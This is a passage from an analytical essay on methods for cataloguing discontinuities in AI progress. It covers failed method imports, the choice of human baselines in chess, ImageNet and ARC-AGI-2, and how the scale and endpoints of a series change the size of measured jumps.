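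One of the three models was GEARS, which uses existing knowledge about how genes are related and had looked like a clear advance when it first appeared. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that it beat an earlier deep-learning model and two baselines designed by its developers. One baseline assumed that changing a gene had no effect on the others, and the second spread the effect through an estimated gene network. The no-effect baseline is easy to beat if most gene changes affect the cell in similar ways. A plain average captures that shared effect.

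This failure may not be final. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, agrees that many tests have found no advantage for foundation models over simple linear baselines, but notes that foundation models do better on measures used in several recent tests. It concludes that the "jury is still out." *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. It claims that a method without neural networks performs at least as well as deep learning models on four datasets.

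### Failures that may be temporary

For a long time, neural networks did not beat the usual methods on tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with one row for each customer. Those methods combine many decision trees, each of which reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the row. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022). They searched extensively for good settings for both, so the neural networks' worse results were not just due to a lack of tuning. The tree-based methods still performed better on medium-sized datasets, and they were also faster to train.

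*Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, an April 2025 survey, reports that neural methods often struggled to beat tree-based models, and that the advantage neural methods showed in some studies shrank as researchers added datasets. But TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data described in *Nature* in 2025, may have changed this, at least for small tables. If so, a catalog that correctly listed tabular data as a failure in 2022 would need to reclassify small tables as a success a few years later.

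Counting at a single date therefore underestimates how often imports eventually succeed. Suppose half of all imports succeed, but only after five years of work. If researchers have tried 100 imports, 60 of them more than five years ago, 30 have succeeded so far. The success rate appears to be 30%, although it will eventually reach 50%. Counting only the 60 older imports gives the correct rate of 50%. A compiler can avoid the problem by reporting the share of imports that succeeded within a fixed period, such as five years, and leaving out those that began more recently.

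The period may have to be short in AI. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, asked AI models to write programs that play games, including the strategy game StarCraft II. At the highest difficulty, none of the programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won a game. Three programs by the newer GPT-6 Astra played 16 games each and won 16, 5 and 12 of them.

Whether a later success reverses an earlier failure also depends on how the compiler defines the imported method. TabPFN is not one of the networks that lost to trees in 2022. If the method is "deep learning," the same import failed at first and may later have succeeded. If each kind of network counts separately, the older ones failed and TabPFN is a new attempt. The broad definition makes almost no failure final, because someone can always invent another neural network, while the narrow one gives many more attempts and a lower success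 rate. The compiler has to choose one definition and use it for both the jumps and the failures.

### Published failures and apparent jumps

Someone might object that these failures are easy to see, since researchers published every one of them. Published failures can also change how a field tests new methods. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which introduced a later deep-learning model, tested it against the linear baseline from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. Another later study, *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, included both decision-tree baselines and the no-change prediction.

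A compiler can find many failures by reading the literature, as the objection says, but published failures are probably a small and unusual part of the total. Researchers re-tested the recommender systems and gene models because people had first presented them as successes. They have little reason to re-test a method that lost in its first trial and nobody adopted, and its inventors may never have written it up.

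Suppose that of 100 imports, 8 produced jumps, 12 seemed to succeed until someone re-tested them, and 80 failed without any publication. A thorough reader of the literature would find 20 attempts and 8 successes, a rate of 40%, when the true rate is 8%.

Weak baselines can also create the appearance of jumps that never happened. Suppose the best standard program for solving a fluid equation takes 5 seconds, and such programs have been doubling in speed every two years. A year later, a neural network solves the equation equally well in 4 seconds. That speedup is worth about eight months of progress, so the network is slightly behind the trend. But its developers compare it with an old program that takes 200 seconds and announce that it is 50 times faster. Someone compiling a catalog who used the old program as the previous record would calculate a discontinuity of more than ten years.

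Correcting such an error lowers the success rate of imports more than their share of jumps. In the earlier example, 16 imports were tried and produced eight of the ten jumps. If two of those eight turn out to be artifacts of weak baselines, the success rate drops from 50% to 38%, because the two artifacts now count as failures. The share of jumps that came from imports drops only from 80% to 75%, or six of the remaining eight, so it is a poor way to detect such errors.

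Comparisons can also be biased against neural networks. A researcher who wants to show that neural networks are overrated may spend a month tuning the simple method and an afternoon on the network. An extensive search for settings, like the one by Grinsztajn and colleagues, is one way to guard against this. Anyone compiling a catalog should therefore check who ran each comparison and how much effort they put into each method.

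### Building a register of attempts

Finding the missing number, how many imports people tried, requires a register of attempts. Each entry pairs a method with a domain, such as deep reinforcement learning with NetHack. Whoever compiles the register lists general methods and domains before checking the results, then searches for evidence that someone tried each method in each domain. Choosing the pairs first prevents a famous success from entering the register just because it is famous.

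Using pairs also keeps popular contests from dominating the count. The NetHack Challenge received 631 submissions, most of them built on the organizers' neural programs. If each counted as an attempt, this single failure would outweigh hundreds of successes elsewhere. The number of submissions is still worth recording, because a method that failed after hundreds of serious attempts has been tested more thoroughly than one a student tried for a week.

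For each pair, the register should give the date of the first known attempt, the best specialized method at the time, and the result of a fair comparison, repeated at fixed intervals. It should also have a way to record mixtures of methods. The best entry in the neural category of the NetHack Challenge relied heavily on hand-written rules, and the language models tested by Cupiał and colleagues did best with hand-written skills. The programs in Huang and Xiao's study are even harder to classify, because a language model writes them but they play without calling any model. If such a program beat every other NetHack player, the register could list it as a success for language models, because one wrote it, or for hand-coded rules, because the program plays by them.

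For many pairs, the compiler will find no evidence of whether anyone tried the method. These should stay in the register as unknown. Suppose the register has 100 pairs, 40 of them have documented attempts, and 8 of those attempts produced jumps. The success rate is 20% if nobody tried the other 60, but 8% if people tried all 60 and failed without reporting it.

Leaderboards are a poor place to look for failures, because sites such as Papers With Code concentrated on record results. Competitions are better, since their organizers receive the losing entries too. The report on the NetHack Challenge ranks only the top eight teams but says that just 28 entrants beat the organizers' neural program in the first phase. Other organizers could publish every entry's score with a short description of its method. Some failures would still be missing, because entrants may try several methods privately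 and submit only the best.

AI systems that do their own research could make complete records much easier to keep. Huang and Xiao saved every version of the programs their models wrote, more than 5,000 in all, and later scored them on test games the models had never seen. In one session, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about 190 hours on the strategy game Civilization and tried some 300 versions, but its final program won none of its 16 test games. In two other sessions under the same conditions, its programs won 12 and 16. The best result alone would suggest that the model had mastered this version of the game, but its average across the three sessions was about 9 wins in 16.

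A compiler can also search for failures in two independent ways and use the overlap to estimate how many the register has missed. Ecologists count animals this way, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a search of competition results finds 40 failed imports, a search of grant reports finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the 40 on the first list, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failures, there are about 100 in total, of which the two searches together found 58 and missed about 42.

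With 8 jumps, the success rate would be 12% using only the known failures and 7% using the estimated total. The true rate is probably lower still, because prominent failures are likely to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the searches seem more thorough than they were.

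## Choosing the human baseline

When people report sudden progress in AI, they often mean that a machine has overtaken humans, not that it has departed from a trend. AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity does not use a human score, so a machine can overtake humans without a discontinuity, or have one while it is still far worse than they are. But anyone who names the year a machine reached human level has to choose which humans to compare it with, such as beginners, average test-takers, professionals or champions. Some researchers use a panel and credit it with whatever any of its members can do.

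In chess, the choice of human baseline can move the date by almost fifty years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, on which a beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. A program from 1957, apparently the first complete chess program, already played at about 800, so machines matched beginners almost as soon as they could play. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not prove that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and passed the best human rating.

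### Decades across the whole range

AI Impacts published similar estimates for four other tasks.

| Task | Lower human level | Upper human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner, by 1961 | World champion, 1994 | Over 33 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
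| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The evidence for some of these dates is thin. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the start of the crossing at about 1956 or, more cautiously, before 1961. Arthur Samuel showed his draughts program on television in 1956, and IBM's share price reportedly rose after shareholders saw it, which is one sign that it played reasonably well. The end date is also debatable. In 1994, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him. Tinsley was also much better than his closest rival, so a catalog that used the second-best player as its baseline might give an earlier date.

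*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) had to rely on informed guesses about the early programs, which had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. At the top of the human range, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a match of only three games. Grace also supports the 2017 date by noting that a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke. She argues that if the older version could beat Ke in more than 11% of games, the new one should beat him more than half the time.

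The StarCraft estimate changes games partway through. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts with the original 1998 game. People who write StarCraft programs told him that a bot could probably beat a beginner at that game from the outset. He ends with StarCraft II, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa describes this as a high professional level, but his table labels the 21-year span "beginner to superhuman." AlphaStar was still not the best player a year later. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that in 2019 it placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, so about 135 people could have been at its level or above.

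Better records might move any of these dates by several years, but the crossings in the four board and video games would still have taken decades.

### Why progress looks sudden near the top

Some people expected AI to go from the worst human performance to the best very quickly. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* describes losing confidence in the argument for this after seeing Grace's evidence that chess programs took about fifty years. Someone who followed only the contests between programs and champions could have mistaken that steady progress for a sudden takeover.

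Suppose a chess program starts at 800 points in 1957 and gains 43 a year, the average rate up to Rybka's 2902. Elo ratings predict the share of points it would score against a human:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((human rating − program rating) ÷ 400))

Against a champion rated 2851, Kasparov's highest rating, the program's expected score stays below 1% for the first 29 years. Much later, it climbs from 40% to 60% in just over three years. In a match of 24 games without draws, that would raise the program's chance of winning from 11% to 79%. After decades in which a match against the champion would have looked pointless, the program would have gone from clear underdog to clear favorite within about one championship cycle, with no change in its rate of improvement.

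Human ranks can exaggerate this effect. Grace notes that the top ranks in Go seem to be closer together than the lower ones, so the same gain in strength moves a program up more ranks at the professional level.

AlphaStar's developers also controlled what the public saw. On November 3, 2018, one of them said it was too early for people to play against it. Less than six weeks later, AlphaStar won all five games against a professional, and a week after that it won all five against MaNa. DeepMind announced both results in January. Progress from the first bots that could beat a beginner to these wins had taken two decades.

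Recent benchmarks tend to start near the top of the human range, which has a similar effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) finds that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below experts to at least their level in one to two years. One of its examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When GPQA's creators tested it in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%. About a year later, models had passed the experts. But the model that scored 39% was already far beyond a beginner in science, and GPQA doesn't show how long AI took to get that far.

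### How many people stand behind the ImageNet baseline

AI crossed the human range faster on ImageNet than on any other task in AI Impacts' table, partly because the human range used for ImageNet is narrow. Millions of people play chess and some devote their lives to it, whereas nobody competes at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) acknowledges that it is unknown how well highly talented and trained people would perform.

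The lower baseline comes from five people: members of the group and a few friends. They could name five categories for each image and got credit if one was right. They had no time limit, so their scores depended partly on their patience. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%.

The upper baseline, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from a single person. The contest's organizers had found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who often missed the right category because they did not know it existed, so the organizers trained two annotators. The one who set the baseline practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 test images. The other practiced on only 100, labeled 258 and made errors on 12.0%, slightly more than the best of AI Impacts' untrained volunteers did. Both annotators worked from a list of all the categories with example pictures and averaged about one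 image a minute.

The organizers also estimated how accurate the two annotators could be together. On 204 images that both had labeled, at least one was right on all but 2.4%, about half the error rate of the 2014 contest winner on the same images. Depending on the baseline chosen, results from these few people give at least five possible dates for human-level image recognition.

| Human baseline | Error rate | Approximate date a machine did better |
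|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 |
| Annotator who practiced on 100 images | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Best of five untrained people | 11% | 2014 |
| Annotator who practiced on 500 images | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Either of the two annotators | About half the 2014 winner's | 2016 |

The last date is especially uncertain because the panel's 2.4% amounts to five images. Chance matters less for the better annotator, and retesting that person would make less difference than choosing another. With 1,500 images, the 95% interval around the 5.1% is roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, and machines passed through that whole range between the 2014 contest and the end of 2015.

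The choice of baseline also affects whether AlexNet counts as overtaking humans. Computers were behind the median untrained person in 2011, and AlexNet put them ahead in one step, but it still made three times as many errors as the better annotator. A catalog that lists AlexNet as the moment when machines overtook people therefore needs to specify which people it is using for comparison.

Labels such as "average" do not settle the choice of baseline. AI Impacts treats the 5.1% error rate, which comes from testing a person, as the threshold for superhuman performance. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by an AI Impacts research question, treats the same rate as average human performance. It sets beginner level at about twice that rate and superhuman level at half of it, though neither of these comes from testing a person. By these definitions, AI reached beginner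 level in 2013, average human level in 2015 and superhuman level in 2017.

### Speed, vision and time in human comparisons

Even when the human is a known professional, the machine may not be doing quite the same task. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines whether AlphaStar's StarCraft victories were fair. StarCraft players have to manage an economy and an army at the same time, so a player who gives commands faster has a large advantage. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed, and in its second game against the professional player MaNa, it averaged 180 actions a minute compared with MaNa's 270. Over each player's fastest five seconds, AlphaStar's rate was 495 actions a minute and MaNa's was 615.

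But MaNa reached his highest speed early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its highest speed in battle, with precise commands to individual units. Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals and found that their fastest bursts in combat usually reached 200 to 350 actions a minute. He could not confirm that any exceeded about 450 once he excluded commands unrelated to the fighting. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its victories over MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that its speed had probably given it a substantial advantage, though he relied on his own judgment to classify commands and was not an expert player.

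AlphaStar could also see the entire map at once, apart from areas hidden from both players, whereas a human has to move a camera and sees one screen at a time. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera too, and MaNa beat it. It may have lost because of the camera, because it had trained for only half as long as the versions that beat him, or because MaNa had found a weakness he could exploit repeatedly. One game isn't enough to tell how much the camera mattered.

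The AlphaStar entry in a catalog should therefore list the program's combat speed and field of view along with the date and opponent. The program that beat a strong professional in December 2018 had faster combat control and a wider view than a human player, and no program with human-like limits on both had done so by then.

In other fields, the comparison can depend on what people were allowed to use. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult medical cases in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% correctly and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not search the internet or consult colleagues during the test, although they could do both at work. Time limits can also reverse a result. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the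 humans scored twice as high as the agents.

### ARC-AGI-2: 60% or 100%

The difference between an individual and a panel is largest for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60%, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, lists human performance as 100%.

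Both figures come from the same testing program. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that 407 people worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, and 62% of the attempts succeeded.

The 100% human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 pools the results of different people and is not any individual's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 technical report* explains that about nine or ten people tried each task, and that the designers required at least two people to solve it within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that even this overstates the result, because some tasks have several parts and solving one part was enough. Its author knows of no one who has solved all 120 tasks that ARC Prize uses to score AI systems.

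A panel can approach 100% even if its members are far from it. Suppose ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a task, independently of one another. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4^10 − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4^9 = 99.8%

An AI model that solved each task 60% of the time would also reach 99.8% if it had ten attempts and needed only two successes. In practice, the true figures would be lower for both people and models, because different people tend to fail on the same hard tasks, as do a model's repeated attempts. But a fair comparison still has to apply the same rule to both, because comparing an AI's single-attempt score with the combined results of ten people makes the AI look worse than it is.

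The panel's score also depends on its size. *H-ARC* (2024) recruited people online and tested them on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark's predecessor. About ten people tried each task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. *H-ARC* notes that this share would have been higher with a thousand people per task.

For ARC-AGI-2, the designers also used the human results to choose the tasks. They tested 1,848 puzzle items and left many out of the final benchmark. If they keep only tasks that two people have solved, the panel will necessarily score 100% on the rest. Some very hard tasks will also get through by luck. A task that only one person in nine can solve has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two people in a group of nine. Choosing tasks this way is again selection on the outcome, applied to puzzles instead of technologies. The evidence would be stronger if the designers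 had fixed a set of tasks first and then found that two people could solve every one.

On the other hand, 60% may be too low for someone trying hard. *ARC-AGI-2* counts any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who glanced at a puzzle and skipped it could lower the success rate. Testers were also paid for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to leave difficult tasks and look for easier ones. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable figure for motivated individuals on ARC-AGI-2, but it would probably fall between 60% and 100%.

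AI scores have risen so quickly that whether AI has passed people now depends on the choice of baseline. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on its medium setting, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The best score was still about 54% at the start of 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, matching the previous best, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. AI therefore passed the average test-taker during the first seven months of 2026. It was still almost ten points below the panel in July, and it can at most tie the panel, which already has the maximum score.

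The 60% figure is the more relevant baseline for judging whether AI now solves these puzzles better than most people. The 100% figure is useful for checking whether the benchmark contains tasks that no human can do, but it is misleading as the score AI must reach to match people.

### Charts that put every human at 100

Many publications have reprinted a chart that shows AI overtaking people on one benchmark after another. To fit different tests on the same graph, it sets the first AI score on each benchmark to 0 and human performance to 100:

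rescaled score = 100 × (AI score − first AI score) ÷ (human score − first AI score)

The formula sets human performance at 100 on every benchmark, regardless of which human was measured. For ImageNet, the starting point is the 28.2% error rate of the 2010 winner, from the first contest. AlexNet's 2012 result then scores 56 if the better annotator is the human baseline, but 140 if the median untrained person is. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the chart shows AlexNet well below human level or far above it.

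Using the better annotator as the baseline also reduces a wide range of people to a single line. With that annotator set at 100, the other annotator is at 70, and the five untrained people are between about 10 and 74. A reader who sees the AI curve cross 100 in 2015 cannot tell that AI had been overtaking individual people for several years.

On such a chart, the same gain in accuracy looks larger when the first AI score was closer to the human score. On GPQA, the experts were 26 percentage points ahead of the first model, so each point of accuracy raises the curve by almost 4. On ARC-AGI-2, if the curve starts at o3's 3.0% and the panel is at 100, each point raises it by only about 1. A benchmark that appeared when AI was already close to human performance will therefore tend to have a steep curve, even if its raw scores improved slowly.

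Small changes to the human score matter more when that gap is narrow. The GPQA experts' score rises from 65% to 74% if we exclude mistakes they later identified. A model that scores 65% would be at 100 on a chart that uses the lower human score and at 74 on one that uses the higher.

Some tasks cannot appear in a catalog because nobody has measured how well people do them, so the formula has no human score to use. This rules out the predictions of gene activity discussed earlier, since researchers compared neural networks with averages and linear models, not with biologists' guesses. In other cases, researchers tested only one kind of person. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* could not establish when poker programs passed beginners, because their developers almost always tested them against professionals. Tasks at which machines matched the chosen human from the start are also missing. The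 first complete chess program already played at about a beginner's level, so the formula would divide by zero if the baseline were a beginner.

These gaps probably make the chart look more dramatic, because researchers have a stronger reason to test people once machines get close to human performance. ImageNet's organizers compared their annotators with the 2014 winner, four years after the contest began. If benchmarks get a human score only when AI is close to matching people, the chart will contain many tasks on which AI soon overtook people and few on which it made no progress.

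Researchers can include a task without testing people by assuming a human score. Margondai and colleagues do this in their own chart of office work and household chores, where they openly assume a human score of 100% because people routinely do such tasks. But people make mistakes at routine work too. The best AI agents completed about 30% of the office tasks. If people would have completed 80% in the same test, the agents were already at about 38% of human performance, not 30%.

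### What to record about the humans

Researchers have begun to write standards for reporting human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. It asks developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers who summarize the human results with something other than an average may have to justify that choice, and this would apply to the 100% human baseline for ARC-AGI-2. The standard asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

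*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three gave some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and some details did not appear in any of the reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a step before testing begins, in which evaluators try out the test and calibrate its baselines. This would help catch problems such as people skipping hard puzzles to reach easier ones.

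A catalog should record the same details for every series that it compares with people, as well as the number of test items and the time allowed. For a panel, it should also record the panel's size and the rule for giving it credit. For games, it should describe the limits on the machine's speed and information. It should also include the raw scores so that readers can substitute another baseline.

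The date of the human test matters because human performance can change. AI Impacts suspects that the record chess rating, set in 2014, is partly due to what top players have learned from computers. A baseline can also change because it is redefined. For ARC-AGI-2's successor, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announces a switch from the second-best player to the median player.

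The compiler should choose the baseline before looking at when machines passed it. Otherwise, someone looking for cases where machines suddenly overtook humans could pick the untrained volunteers for ImageNet, the match against MaNa for StarCraft and the average test-taker for ARC-AGI-2. Where the data allow, the catalog could give both the date machines passed an ordinary person and the date they passed the best known human performance, so that readers can see how long machines took to get from one to the other.

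## Choosing the start, the end and the scale of a series

After choosing a series, a compiler has to decide where it starts, where it ends and what scale to measure it on. These decisions can make a jump several times larger or smaller, and some make a large jump impossible to record.

### AlexNet on three scales

The size of AlexNet's jump depends on the scale used to measure it. The winners of the ImageNet contest mislabeled 28.2% of the test images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to the organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). AlexNet mislabeled 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures this advance on three scales, which give discontinuities of about 3, 4 and 6 years.

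| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | −1.826 | −1.955 | −2.608 | 4.1 years |
| Inverse of the error rate (images per mistake) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 5.7 years |

On the raw scale, the error rate had been falling by 2.4 points a year, and AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points. That is 3.9 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 2.9 years. On the logarithmic scale, equal proportional reductions count as equal progress, and on the inverse scale, improvements count for even more when errors are already rare. AI Impacts considers these two scales more plausible than the raw one, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

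None of the three results reaches the group's ten-year threshold, and on the raw scale no result could have. A program that labeled every image correctly would have gained 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress, for a discontinuity of 9.75 years. In general, the largest discontinuity a percentage score can show is the remaining error divided by the yearly gain, minus the years since the last result. With one result a year, a benchmark can contain a ten-year discontinuity only if it has at least 11 years of progress left at its earlier rate. Fast-moving benchmarks rarely have that much left, so the absence of ten-year discontinuities on this scale is weak evidence that their progress was smooth.

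The other two scales have no such limit, since a perfect score is infinitely far away on both. To be ten years ahead, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the inverse scale. Its developers also submitted a version trained on extra images, which had an error rate of 15.3%, but even that was only about 7 years ahead on the inverse scale.

The choice of scale matters less here than the weakness of the earlier trend, which consists of a single year's improvement. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and four in 2011. The 2010 winner, a team led by NEC, does not appear among the 2011 entrants, and the 2011 winner had come second in 2010 with an error rate of 33.6%. If NEC had not entered in 2010, the record would have fallen by 7.8 points the following year instead of 2.4, and AlexNet's discontinuity on the raw scale would have been 0.2 years. If the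 2011 winner had not entered in 2011 instead, nobody would have beaten the 2010 record that year, so the earlier rate would have been zero and the formula would have given no finite answer.

### How Constantin and AI Impacts can both be right

In 2017, Sarah Constantin compared AI performance before and after the rise of deep learning on her site, srconstantin. She called deep learning "clearly" a discontinuous advance in image recognition. She also saw a discontinuity in speech recognition in 2011, but no clear sign that deep learning had beaten the earlier trend in strategy games or language tasks.

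Constantin and AI Impacts judged ImageNet differently because they used different standards. AI Impacts also found that AlexNet was years ahead of the trend, but by less than the ten years it required. Constantin looked for breaks in graphs and set no minimum size, and a jump equal to four years of progress is easy to see on a graph that covers six years.

AI Impacts also stopped at AlexNet, whereas Constantin followed the contest to 2016. She first concluded that progress was slowing, then added a correction at the top of her post. It said that performance had improved roughly linearly on a logarithmic scale from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012. The contest's winning results show why she changed her mind. The 2015 and 2017 results come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

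| Year | Winning error rate | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 a year | 21% a year |

AlexNet's advance is by far the largest in percentage points, and later gains shrink. But two later winners cut a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet did. The error rate fell by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, so AlexNet brought a little less than one year of progress at the pace that followed. On this proportional scale, 2012 looks more like the start of faster progress than an isolated leap.

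The new pace probably reflects a change of method. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two contests, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). A year later, the vast majority of entries used deep learning. The results from the two years before AlexNet therefore show how fast the older methods were improving. Those methods had stalled by 2012, when the runner-up's error rate of 26.2% was slightly worse than the previous year's best.

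Some slowdowns still show on a logarithmic scale. Constantin found that the best error rate on MNIST, a test of recognizing handwritten digits, fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, then took about 15 more years to reach 0.21%. Each period roughly halved the error rate, but the second lasted three times as long.

### Starting scores that are low by design

Builders of new benchmarks often try their questions on current models and throw out the ones the models can answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, was built this way. This is a sensible way to keep a test useful for a while, but it also lowers the first score in the series.

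Such a series can rise without any progress. Suppose a model always answers 200 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, always fails 600, and gets the other 200 right half the time. The builders test it once and keep the 700 questions it failed, including 100 that it can sometimes answer. Its official score is therefore zero, but a second run would get about 50 of the 700 right, or 7%. Another model of equal overall ability may score higher still, because the builders kept questions that the first model failed, whether or not the other model would fail them.

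Removing easier questions from a benchmark can lower or raise the count of discontinuities. A compiler who treats the resulting artificial rise as part of the earlier trend will overestimate the earlier rate and make later jumps look smaller. But if several models in a row score near zero, the earlier rate will also be close to zero, and almost any real improvement will count as decades of progress, even though the models may have been improving on the questions that the builders removed.

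Benchmark series can have this problem even if nobody screens individual questions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize designs each version of its ARC-AGI tests to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence. When models catch up on one version, the next tests something they still do badly. A catalog that treats each version as a separate series will contain a succession of series that start low and rise steeply.

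Selection can also exclude jumps. To forecast GPT-4's performance, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. This makes trends easier to extrapolate but leaves out every problem on which models went from never succeeding to succeeding.

### Stopping at victory, saturation or the end of the data

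A series can end because a machine beats a champion, because scores approach the maximum, or because the compiler collected the data that year. A chess series could end with Deep Blue's victory in 1997, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the best program's rating in 2024 as 3643. That is a gain of about 41 points a year from Rybka's 2902 in 2006, almost the same as the average of 43 a year before 2006. The comparison is rough because different rating lists are not strictly comparable. Even so, a series that stopped at a human milestone would leave out decades of progress and the evidence that the pace did not change notably when programs passed people.

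ImageNet's classification contest ended after 2017, when the winning error rate was already below 2.5%. After that, even a great improvement in image recognition could have lowered the error rate by only about two percentage points. The end of the series therefore reflects the limits of the test, not a lack of progress in the field.

AI Impacts' formula protects a jump from this problem in one respect, because it uses only earlier results. AlexNet will be 2.9 years ahead on the raw scale however much longer the series continues. The measure that Ott and colleagues used in their study of thousands of benchmarks lacks this property. They divided each improvement by the whole distance from the first result to the last:

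relative improvement = (new result − previous result) ÷ (last result − first result)

If the ImageNet series ends with AlexNet, AlexNet's 9.4-point gain makes up 80% of the total improvement of 11.8 points. Extending the series to 2014 reduces AlexNet's share to 44%, and extending it to 2017 reduces the share to 36%. If the series started in 2011 and ended in 2012, AlexNet would account for all of the improvement. If the series started with AlexNet, AlexNet would get no score, because the first result only sets the starting point.

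Ott and colleagues used each benchmark's first and last results as its floor and ceiling because the natural limits of a score are often misleading. Guessing on a test with two equally common answers scores 50%, not 0%, and mislabeled examples can put 100% out of reach. A realistic floor and ceiling for each benchmark would be better, but nobody had worked these out for thousands of benchmarks.

The relative improvements in a series add up to 100%, so if there are only two, at least one must be 50% or more. The measure therefore makes improvements on new benchmarks look large. This may have contributed to the slight cluster of large relative improvements that Ott and colleagues found in language processing in 2018 and 2019. They suggest that AI's language abilities may have begun to improve rapidly then. But researchers also created many new language benchmarks in those years, and some would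 have had few results by the time the data ended. Ott and colleagues warn that the end of their data probably made some benchmarks look abandoned.

ImageNet appears in the same paper as an example of continuous growth. Constantin saw a discontinuity in ImageNet, and AI Impacts measured a jump, but one below its threshold. Anyone who cites one of these verdicts should say which years and scale it refers to.

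### When the test changes during the series

Even two results with the same date and benchmark may not belong in the same series. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model's best score was 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

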